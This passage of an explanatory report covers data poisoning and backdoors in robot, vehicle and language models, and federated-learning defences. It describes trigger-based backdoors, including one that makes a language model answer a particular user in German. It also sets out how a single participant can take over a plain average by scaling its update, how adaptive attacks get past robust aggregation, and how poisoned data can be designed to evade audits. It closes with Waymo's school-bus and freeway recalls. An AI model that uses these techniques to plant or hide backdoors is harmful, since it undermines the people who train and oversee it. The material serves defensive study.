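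Adding clean data can sometimes strengthen a backdoor instead of diluting it. Clarke and colleagues found this with an image classifier and with language models. In the language test, they told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered him in German 72% of the time. When they kept the total at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest with 30% poisoned and vanished when all were poisoned, so a smaller poisoned share wasn't always safer.

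Robot studies haven't yet shown whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned demonstrations. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoned share from 2% to 4% and then 10%, the attack's success rate on OpenVLA rose from 61.1% to 75.4% and then 75.7%, but the number of poisoned demonstrations rose too, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. Bühler and Schutera estimate that 1% of LeRobot's community collection would be about 230 episodes. If only the number matters, three might be enough. They don't determine which matters, and nobody has tested either possibility at the scale of a commercial fleet. A direct test would keep three poisoned episodes and increase the clean ones from 320 to 3,200 and then 32,000.

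Such a test would also have to control how long the model trains. With $p$ poisoned and $c$ clean episodes, sampled equally often,

$$\text{poisoned draws} = \text{total draws} \times \frac{p}{p+c}$$

Suppose training draws an episode at random a million times. It would draw three poisoned episodes about 9,300 times in total if they were mixed with 320 clean ones, but about 94 times if they were mixed with 32,000. If the company also trained 100 times as long on the larger dataset, it would draw them about 9,400 times. Souly and colleagues trained for longer on larger datasets in their main experiments, so the model saw the same number of poisoned documents whatever the dataset's size. A robot company that adds clean episodes without training for longer might get more protection from them.

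Episodes and documents aren't equivalent either. LeRobot's community collection contains 10.6 million frames, about 460 per episode, so three episodes could provide well over a thousand frames for training. A collection trigger could also give a poisoned episode extra weight, as with the forged tyre clips in the Tesla example.

### Tracing and signing recordings

A provenance record shows which robot, site and operator an episode came from, which software was running, and who changed the file afterwards. It doesn't prevent poisoning, but if engineers discover one bad episode, they can find everything else from the same source and retrain the model without it. Bühler and Schutera argue that open robotics projects should prioritize provenance, but they didn't test how much it would help.

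With signed uploads, each robot uses a secret key to compute a code from the recording. The server can check that the file came from that robot and that nobody has altered it since. This would stop an outsider from submitting fake clips under a real robot's name. It wouldn't stop a customer from staging a scene in front of the cameras, or a technician from setting an unusual pose. An attacker who controls the robot's software may also be able to get false recordings signed. None of these poisoning experiments included signed recordings, so there is no measurement of how many attacks signing would prevent.

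A company can also limit the share of training data that comes from any one source. This works better if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned episodes rather than their number, because a 0.1% limit on a store of a million episodes still lets each source contribute 1,000.

### Auditing the data

Some of the poisoned episodes in these studies would be easy to find. Bühler and Schutera repeated a single camera image for the whole episode, and dataset inspectors already check for frozen cameras. In Huang and colleagues' demonstrations, the instruction named one object while the robot picked up another. Holk and colleagues' program checks for this kind of mismatch, but they didn't test it on backdoors.

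*RoboDrop* (2026) describes another audit, which checks whether training on an episode pushes the model in a direction that fits trusted data. The audit improved policies trained on recordings that were artificially damaged or contained real collection mistakes. It needs a clean reference set, which people may have to collect or check by hand. Unlike accidental damage, poisoned data may also be designed to evade an audit. Bühler and Schutera list as an open question how many poisoned episodes can escape an auditor.

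Checking each supplier's data separately can miss a backdoor. An engineer who trained a test model only on the 5,000 number lists for Michael would have found nothing wrong, even though the same lists created a backdoor in the model trained on the mixed dataset. A better test would be to train a model on the supplier's data together with the company's own. Even then, engineers would find the backdoor only if they happened to try the cue.

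Audits also have to cover artificial data. The safety filter supplied with Cosmos did not detect the attacks by Rathbun and colleagues, and it even allowed a direct request to pick up a handgun. The researchers then showed a separate video-checking model ten generated videos for each dangerous object, all with the robot picking it up. The model was right about all ten oil videos but only one of the ten fork videos.

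### Retraining and filtering

A company that suspects a backdoor can continue training the model on data it trusts. This helped only a little against Huang and colleagues' backdoor, and other defences also had limited effects in simulation and on real robots.

| Defence | Backdoor tested | Attack success | Ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 more training steps on clean data | Huang and colleagues | 86.4% → 73.4% | 95.2% → 90.2% |
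| Blurring camera images | Huang and colleagues | 86.4% → 72.6% | 95.2% → 91.0% |
| Directing the model's attention to relevant parts of the image | Guo and colleagues | 90.0% → 89.7% | 85.5% → 85.3% |
| Screening instructions with a language model | Li and colleagues | 75.4% → 54.7% | Not given |
| Adding a protective text to every instruction | Li and colleagues | 75.4% → 0% | Fell to 0% |

The protective text stopped the backdoor only because it stopped the robot from doing anything useful. Part of the improvement from retraining and blurring may have a similar cause, since a robot that becomes clumsier will also fail more often at the attacker's task.

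How well retraining on clean data removes a backdoor depends on the backdoor. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), an older backdoor in OpenVLA still worked in 31.7% of trials after such retraining, while one designed to survive it worked in 95.3%. A company therefore can't assume that training a downloaded model on clean data has made it safe. The study doesn't show that poisoned recordings alone could create such a durable backdoor, because the attacker tampered with the base model before the user received it.

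A company that knows when the poisoned episodes arrived can do better by returning to a model from before that date and retraining it without them. To do this, it needs the old model, the provenance records and some reason to suspect a particular source.

Other defences work while the robot is running. *TrustVLA* (2026) describes a program that finds and covers a small part of the image that has an unusual influence on the model. The program made two known backdoors less successful without retraining the model. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *When Attention Betrays* that also hides suspicious regions, then reconstructs the image without the cue. Both methods need the cue to be in the image, so they offer no obvious protection against a backdoor that responds to the arm's starting pose.

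## Fleets that share model updates instead of recordings

Some customers won't release video of their factories or homes. Federated learning lets a company train a shared model without collecting these recordings. Each robot or site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, the change in the model's parameters. This keeps the recordings private, but it also means the company's engineers can't audit them or trace them to their source.

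### Averaging the updates

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method for phones, which hold private photos and messages. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own data, and the server combines their updates:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

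Here $\theta$ is the current model's parameters, and $K$ is the number of participants. Participant $k$'s update, $\Delta_k$, is its parameters after training minus $\theta$. Participant $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total for all participants. A site with 900 of the 1,000 episodes therefore gets a weight of 0.9, as it would if the company pooled the recordings and sampled them equally.

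If each participant takes one training step on all its data, the result is identical to one step on the pooled data, but every step requires a round of communication. McMahan and colleagues had participants take many steps between rounds, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. However, the participants' copies of the model drift apart between rounds, especially if their data differ.

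*FedVLA* (2025) points out that robot recordings often come from people's homes and can expose private information, which gives companies a reason to share model updates instead. A warehouse customer may also want to hide its products from competitors. But updates don't fully protect the data. McMahan and colleagues note that in a simple text model, an update can reveal exactly which words someone typed.

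Federated learning can also save bandwidth, depending on the size of the model. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning…*, tested it with π0.5, whose full update is 7.24 GB. Over 100 rounds, each site would upload 724 GB, about as much as one of AgiBot's phone-packing robots records in 30 hours. If the sites train only a small add-on to the model, the total falls to 24 GB, or one hour of recording. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 97.5% of trials either way. For a smaller model, SmolVLA, training only the add-on lowered success from 75.25% to 55.25%.

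Duan and colleagues divided 40 simulated tasks among eight sites and compared federated training with training on pooled data:

| Model | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.75% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA | 90.0% | 75.25% |

The two methods did about equally well for π0.5, differing by only two successes in 400 trials. On real robot arms at two and three sites, pooled training stayed ahead, which the researchers attribute to differences in how the arms were calibrated. In *FedDRMan*, Pal, Roy and colleagues (2026) likewise found that robots with different tasks can produce incompatible updates. Their method keeps each site's copy close to the shared model's behaviour during training. It reached 80.7% in simulation, 11.6 points above the next-best federated method they tested.

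### How one participant can take over the average

A plain average places no limit on how far one update can move the model. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single hostile participant can make any weighted average equal whatever value it chooses. If it knows the other updates, it can calculate the one it needs to send. It may not even need to send an unusual update. In Duan and colleagues' system, each site reports its own $n_k$, so unless the server checks, a site could give its update more weight by claiming to have far more data than it does.

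Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used oversized updates to plant backdoors in an image classifier trained by 100 participants. The attacker trained its copy to classify cars with a chosen feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. The server would divide the update by 100, so the attacker multiplied it by 100 first. After one round, the shared model classified almost all test images with the feature as birds, and its ordinary accuracy was unaffected. The test images for each feature were variations of only three pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how well the backdoor worked on other cars.

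An attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and sent oversized updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their own data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can train its model to look normal to a program that checks for unusual updates. The server may be unable to run such a check, because many federated systems protect participants' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

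*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls replacing the model in this way highly effective but less realistic. It adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as others keep training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that backdoors fade faster when the cue resembles honest participants' data. An attacker might therefore choose as the cue an object that no other site in the fleet sees.

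### Five updates, one of them hostile

Suppose five sites with equal amounts of data are training the kitchen robots' stopping distance, which is now 1.00 m. Four honest sites send changes of +8, +10, +11 and +15 cm. The fifth sends −144 cm to make every robot stop at 0.80 m. The changes add up to −100 cm, so the average is −20 cm.

The server can use a different rule to combine them. It can limit the size of each update, for example by shrinking anything over 15 cm to 15 cm. It can take the median, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. Or it can use Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, which keeps one update and discards the others. Krum gives each update a score:

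$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $K-f-2$ updates closest to update $i$, and $f$ is the number of hostile participants the rule should withstand. With $K=5$ and $f=1$, Krum adds the squared distances to the two closest updates. For the +10 cm update, these are 1 and 4, so its score is 5. The other honest updates score 13, 10 and 41, and the hostile one scores 46,820. Krum keeps the +10 cm update because it has the lowest score.

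| Rule | Calculation | Change | New stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (8 + 10 + 11 + 15 − 144) / 5 | −20 cm | 0.80 m |
| Limit of 15 cm | (8 + 10 + 11 + 15 − 15) / 5 | +5.8 cm | 1.06 m |
| Median | Middle value | +10 cm | 1.10 m |
| Trimmed mean | (8 + 10 + 11) / 3 | +9.7 cm | 1.10 m |
| Krum | Lowest score | +10 cm | 1.10 m |

The honest sites alone would have averaged +11 cm, so the last three rules almost eliminate the attack's effect. In a real model, the median and trimmed mean work on each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole updates. Krum's guarantee requires $K > 2f+2$, so it needs at least five participants to withstand one attacker. The proof also assumes that the honest participants draw their data from the same distribution.

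The defences work well here partly because the honest sites nearly agree. As long as most sites are honest, an attacker can't push the median outside the range of the honest updates. But if that range runs from −50 to +50 cm, the attacker can do much more damage while looking normal.

### Attacks on driving and engine models

These rules did badly against a well-informed attacker in a simulated driving test. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a car's acceleration while the vehicles ahead and behind braked to a stop. Two of the ten participants were hostile. The table shows how often the trained model avoided a collision under some of the attacks.

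| Attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 14.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trim | 15.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 100% |
| MinMax | 12.7% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive | 14.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 13.7% |

Each of the four rules stopped some attacks, but none stopped the adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the rule and everyone's updates. This is a worst case, since a real attacker would rarely know so much. The researchers' own defence, which compares updates with each other and with those from earlier rounds, prevented all collisions in these tests, even when 40% of the participants were hostile.

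Testing before release would probably catch such a large rise in collisions, but it might miss a backdoor. In 2022, *Navigation as Attackers Wish* described how one participant could plant a backdoor in a federated model that navigates buildings by following instructions. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, tested a backdoor that hides engine faults when sensor readings contain a chosen cue. With plain averaging among four simulated airlines, it worked 94.9% of the time, with no statistically significant change in accuracy on clean data. Krum cut that success rate to about a tenth. But Krum's guarantee doesn't apply with only four participants, so a different attack might have got past it.

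Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedWM-Guard*, propose checking what an update does rather than how large or unusual it is. When cars jointly train a world model, a hostile update could leave the model's short-term predictions intact but make an obstacle disappear from its predictions a few seconds ahead. Their server would try each update on secret test scenes before accepting it. They have published a plan for testing this defence but no results. The server would also need to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

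### When the unusual site is honest

Suppose instead that the fifth site is honest but has a slippery floor, and sends +100 cm. The median is +11 cm and Krum again keeps +10 cm, so the slippery floor has almost no effect on the model. The plain average, +28.8 cm, is too high for the other floors and too low for the slippery one.

The rules do more harm when the model could have learned to treat the two floors differently. Give the robots a wheel-slip sensor, and add a parameter for how much earlier to stop when it detects slipping. The four sites with dry floors have no data on this, so they send a change of 0. The fifth site needs +100 cm. In each round, it sends whatever change is still missing:

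| Rule | Extra stopping distance after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 89 cm |
| Limit of 15 cm | 30 cm |
| Median, trimmed mean or Krum | 0 cm |

With the last three rules, the model would never learn to stop earlier on a slippery floor, however many rounds it trained. But the update that teaches this looks like one from an attacker planting the orange-cone backdoor, because both make a large change to a parameter that nobody else's data affects. The server can't tell them apart from the numbers alone, and a size limit would let both changes into the model gradually.

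Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this loss in an experiment with no attackers. Twenty participants trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others. The participants had similar data in one version of the experiment and different data in the other.

| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
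|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

According to the researchers, the results for Krum and the median on different data correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest. An attacker can make this worse without sending anything unusual. When 5 of 25 participants copied one honest participant's updates, accuracy on different data fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median. The plain average still reached 92.7%, so in this case the defences reduced accuracy.

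Centred clipping avoided most of the loss in both tests. It limits how far each update can lie from an estimate of the average, without discarding any. Karimireddy and colleagues also propose bucketing, in which the server averages small random groups of updates and then applies a rule such as Krum to the group averages. This makes an unusual site stand out less, but a hostile update contaminates its whole group, so with groups of two, the hostile share of the averages can be double that of the original updates. The researchers judged these methods by overall accuracy and did not consider backdoors, so the results don't show whether a method that preserves rare data also keeps out a backdoor.

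The loss can be hard to see in an average. Zhang and colleagues' defence wrongly rejected 2.5% of honest participants when there was no attack. With ten participants, that could mean rejecting each one occasionally, or the same unusual site in a quarter of all rounds. Their driving test couldn't show much of this harm, because every rule scored 100% without an attack. Liu and Papadimitratos call it an open question how to avoid rejecting vehicles with rare but safety-critical experience. According to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a falsely accused participant can also lose payments and reputation, and be discouraged from taking part.

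Another option is to share only part of the model. Mitra and colleagues had the airlines jointly train the layers that interpret sensor readings but keep their own final layers. This closed about 70% of the gap in prediction error between each airline training alone and training on pooled data. It gave no protection against the backdoor by itself, but combined with Krum it reduced the attack's success rate to 2.8%, with a small loss of accuracy. The drawback for a fleet is that a new site has no final layers of its own until it has collected some data.

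### Which companies use it

Tesla, Nomagic and AgiBot all send recordings to a central store. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes the clearest commercial example of federated learning for vehicles. NVIDIA uses this method because laws in China, the European Union and elsewhere restrict the export of driving data. By October 2024, its system had been in production for more than a year, and NVIDIA had used it to train and release a dozen models, most of which did at least as well as models trained in one country.

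The two participants in NVIDIA's system are training systems, not individual cars, and each holds a huge amount of data. The server collects updates from one at a time instead of averaging them, so defenses that compare updates, such as Krum or a median, wouldn't work. A hostile participant also wouldn't need to enlarge its update to keep averaging from diluting it. The risk is probably low while NVIDIA controls the training at both sites, but it would matter if rival carmakers joined.

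Most of NVIDIA's models recognise things such as traffic signs, vehicle lights and parking barriers. Two are closer to controlling motion. PathNet identifies the path the car takes, and PredictionNet tracks objects and predicts their trajectories. NVIDIA doesn't describe any of the models as issuing steering or braking commands. Its more recent overview, *Industry Use Cases*, mentions only "perception and safety models" for vehicles and doesn't name a carmaker.

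The automation company Festo and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) trained picking robots at five stations, three at Festo and two at KIT. KIT's *Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the robots learned to grasp items they had never seen before, without the stations sharing images or grasping points. Such a model helps determine where a robot's arm moves. This was a research project, and when it ended, KIT was still looking for partners to develop it further.

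None of these accounts describes a company using federated learning for a model that directly controls deployed robots or cars. According to an abstract for the conference session *Software-Defined Vehicles, Digital Twins, and Connected AI Platforms*, most federated projects in transport are still pilots. *Co-VLA* (2026) calls federated training of vision-language-action models underexplored and names FedVLA (2025) as the first work on it.

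## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses in Austin

Waymo owns its robotaxis and can send new driving software to all of them within a couple of weeks, so a fault in that software can also reach the whole fleet. In September 2025, after a new release, its cars began driving past stopped school buses, and they kept doing so after Waymo sent out a fix. In the public records of the case, which come from Waymo, two federal agencies and the Austin school district, no one identifies training data as the cause.

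American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Passing a bus with its stop arm out is illegal in all 50 states.

### A new release in September

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car without a safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a stopped school bus. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove past the extended stop arm on the other side. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, used this document to open an investigation on 17 October, after learning of the incident from a media report. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had probably been other such incidents.

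Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software also has features that keep a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem before, but with the new predictions, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way.

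As a hypothetical example, suppose a car moves out of the way when its software estimates more than a 70% chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle. If the old prediction method estimates 20% for a bus that is letting children off and the new one estimates 80%, the car will now drive off, even if it recognises the bus and its lights as well as before.

By Waymo's account, then, this was a regression. The company estimated that all 3,067 affected vehicles had the defect, since they ran the same software. The first known event was also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo doesn't say where this happened, so it's unclear whether it was the Atlanta incident.

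In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

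### The district's count

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The camera company's staff filter the recordings, and the district's police then decide whether to send a citation. The district's count of illegal passes therefore didn't depend on what Waymo noticed or chose to report.

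On 20 November, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. The letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), adds that five of these violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school.

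Four days later Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would suspend service and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall in early December but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The recall, filed on 10 December, didn't change the cars, because they already had the update.

The cars involved in the letter's five violations may still have had the old software, because Waymo began installing the update on 5 November and took 12 days to finish. The violations therefore don't show that the update failed. The district's count began in August, but Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, so some of the 19 violations may have had a different cause, which the update wasn't designed to fix.

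The later violations are more informative because they happened after every car had the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. By then the district's total was 24, and federal investigators mention a further incident on 14 January.

Waymo told the station that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The district's numbers are consistent with this. Its total rose by five in the eight weeks after the letter. If about two of those weeks were holidays, the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have added nine, but the difference could easily be chance.

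### Two cars, seven buses and four hours

In early December, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo buses and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The tests lasted four hours, and Hafezizadeh said his staff did everything Waymo asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he told School Transportation News.

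Waymo described the session as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This is a sensible way to collect data on a rare situation, because cars on ordinary trips meet stopped buses only by chance and briefly. In a car park, engineers can record the same bus from many angles and with different light patterns. But the recordings won't include children crossing or drivers who ignore the bus unless the staff stage them, and the software has to cope with both on a real street.

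Neither the November update nor the December session quickly ended the violations. The violations that followed don't show that the data were useless, though. In its January statement to FOX 7 Austin, Waymo said it was still reviewing what it had learned, so the recordings may not have influenced any software the cars were running in December.

### The remote worker's answer

The best-documented violation happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described it in a preliminary account published in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. It was daylight and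 the weather was clear.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, the car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

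This differs from the fault in the recall report, in which the software moved the car because it wrongly determined that the car was in the way. Here, the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer, which correcting the priority feature wouldn't have prevented. The software also contributed, because it was uncertain about a bus with flashing lights in daylight and acted on a single answer.

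The NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause and doesn't explain why the worker answered "No". The worker may have had a poor view, misread the question or made some other mistake. Almost six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had told Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote workers around stopped school buses and the criteria that they or the software use to decide whether a car may proceed.

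### If such an answer became a training label

No source shows that Waymo trained a model on this answer. But a company would have good reason to keep such exchanges because they pair a difficult scene with a human answer, as the calls for help from Nomagic's picking robots do. Other companies could also have to decide whether to train on such exchanges. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, says its remote specialists provide context when a truck requests support but don't drive the trucks.

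The worker's "No" would be wrong as a training label. It would also be ambiguous, because the question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A model trained on that answer could learn that this kind of vehicle isn't a school bus, or that lights like these don't count as active.

The harm this does depends on whether the workers' mistakes are scattered or systematic. Suppose a car stays stopped if its model estimates the chance of active signals at above 90%, drives on if the estimate is below 10%, and refers the decision to a worker otherwise. The training data contain 1,000 recordings of buses seen from a difficult angle, all with active signals. If the model can't tell these recordings apart, the chance it learns to predict for each one is the share of them labelled "Yes".

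| Wrong answers among 1,000 | Chance the model learns | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | Stays put |
| 300 | 70% | Asks a worker |
| 950 | 5% | Drives on without asking |

Workers would be unlikely to get 950 of 1,000 wrong through carelessness, but they might if the picture on their screens regularly hid the lights, for example because it was a still taken between two flashes. In the last row, retraining gives the car high confidence in the wrong answer. It and every other car with the same model would then no longer send the question that gave a person the chance to stop the car.

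A label based on the outcome might not reveal the mistake. The Waymo car hit nothing and could continue its trip, so a check only for collisions would record a success. Copying other drivers wouldn't help either, because five of them passed the same bus.

A company could get a better label from the bus's cameras, which recorded the violation, or from the Waymo car's cameras, which probably had a clear view of the stop arms as the car drove past. A labelling program with access to the car's whole clip, like the ones Tesla used in 2021, could use the frames from that moment to correct the worker's answer before training.

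### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that happened after it. The agency wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, most of them after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

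A recall query isn't a finding that the fix failed, and incidents didn't necessarily become more frequent just because most came after the fix. The faulty release had been widely in use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 30 incidents before the fix and 40 after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 15 to fewer than four.

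Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the real numbers, because the agency's filing keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Reuters gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure comes from the district's letter a year earlier, and the total there had reached 24 by January. Most of those 24 happened before the fix was complete, while most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it, so NHTSA's total must include many incidents that the public counts leave out. Those incidents could have happened later or in other cities, or Waymo could have reported them itself.

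In a reply to the press quoted by Bot Mutiny, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is some evidence that later changes worked where the November update had not been enough, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first event in Waymo's recall report.

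### Better than human drivers?

In December 2025, Waymo told Axios that it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. It also said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. But a fleet could injure very few pedestrians and still pass stopped school buses too often, because most illegal passings don't end in a crash.

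The most relevant way to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers is by how often each illegally passes a stopped school bus per encounter. Waymo's safety board looked at human drivers' rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations in all. Waymo's 24 are about 0.3% of that. If Waymo's cars made up 1% of the traffic that met stopped buses over the same period, they illegally passed buses about a third as often per encounter as the average vehicle, but if they made up 0.1%, they did so more than three times as often. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would help make the comparison.

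Pickford acknowledged that 24 looked like "a small drop in the bucket", but added that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. His comparison treats Waymo's fleet as one driver that kept offending. That is partly reasonable, because the cars share software and a lesson from one violation should reach them all. But the 98% figure doesn't prove that tickets teach people to stop, since someone who rarely meets a school bus would be unlikely to get two tickets in one semester anyway. Most of Waymo's individual cars may not have had a second violation either.

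### No document blames the training data

Waymo's model may have failed in Texas because it was trained on too few Texas school buses. The experiments on moving driving models between cities make this explanation plausible, but no public document says that this is what happened.

Waymo blames a changed prediction method and its interaction with an existing feature. The recall report doesn't specify whether that method is a trained model. Even if it is, Waymo could have changed the model's design, its training data or the code that uses its output. The Atlanta incident counts against an explanation limited to Texas. In several incidents the car first stopped or slowed for the bus, so it had probably recognised at least that there was a reason to stop.

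Other details do suggest that recognition was part of the problem. The car on East Oltorf Street sent a query about whether a school bus with active signals was present, and Waymo wanted recordings of different light patterns. Hafezizadeh said that some cars didn't stop for the bus at all, which fits less well with a car that stops and then determines that it is in the way. There may have been several causes. None of this shows that the training data lacked Texas buses, since a model can fail to recognize a scene even after training on many examples of it.

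Waymo could test whether missing data caused the incidents by training two versions of its model, one with recordings of Austin's school buses and one without, and replaying the incidents with both. If only the version trained without the recordings drove past the buses, missing data would be a likely cause. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its tests and analyses of the incidents, and has also asked whether its approach to school buses varies by location.

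### The freeway recalls of 2026

Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, describes six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

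The company says the May events may have happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or because it failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which a reasonable aim (not blocking a bus) overrode a more important one. Seven cars also made the same kind of mistake in one area on one day, which shows how failures cluster when every car runs the same software.

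In an updated filing of 2 July, Waymo reported that it had begun returning cars to freeways on 25 June and that all of them had the new software by 29 June. Closed lanes caused trouble again in the autumn, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed a second recall on 19 November and was still working on a permanent fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or injury. As with the school buses, a software update did not end the problem, but no published account so far attributes it to training data.

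Press reports give different vehicle counts for the freeway problem because they refer to different filings. The June recall covers 3,871 vehicles and the November recall covers 4,488. A separate recall over flooded roads, acknowledged in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles, a number easily confused with 3,871.

| Recall | Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Generation of driving system |
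|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Fifth |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Fifth, if capable of driverless freeway trips |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth |

The counts can't be added together, because one car can be part of several recalls. The share of Waymo's fleet covered by the school-bus query also depends on which count is used. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, writes that the query's 2,895 vehicles are nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns. That matches the June count of 3,871, but 2,895 is only about 65% of the 4,488 vehicles in the November recall.

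## Testing and staged release of retrained models

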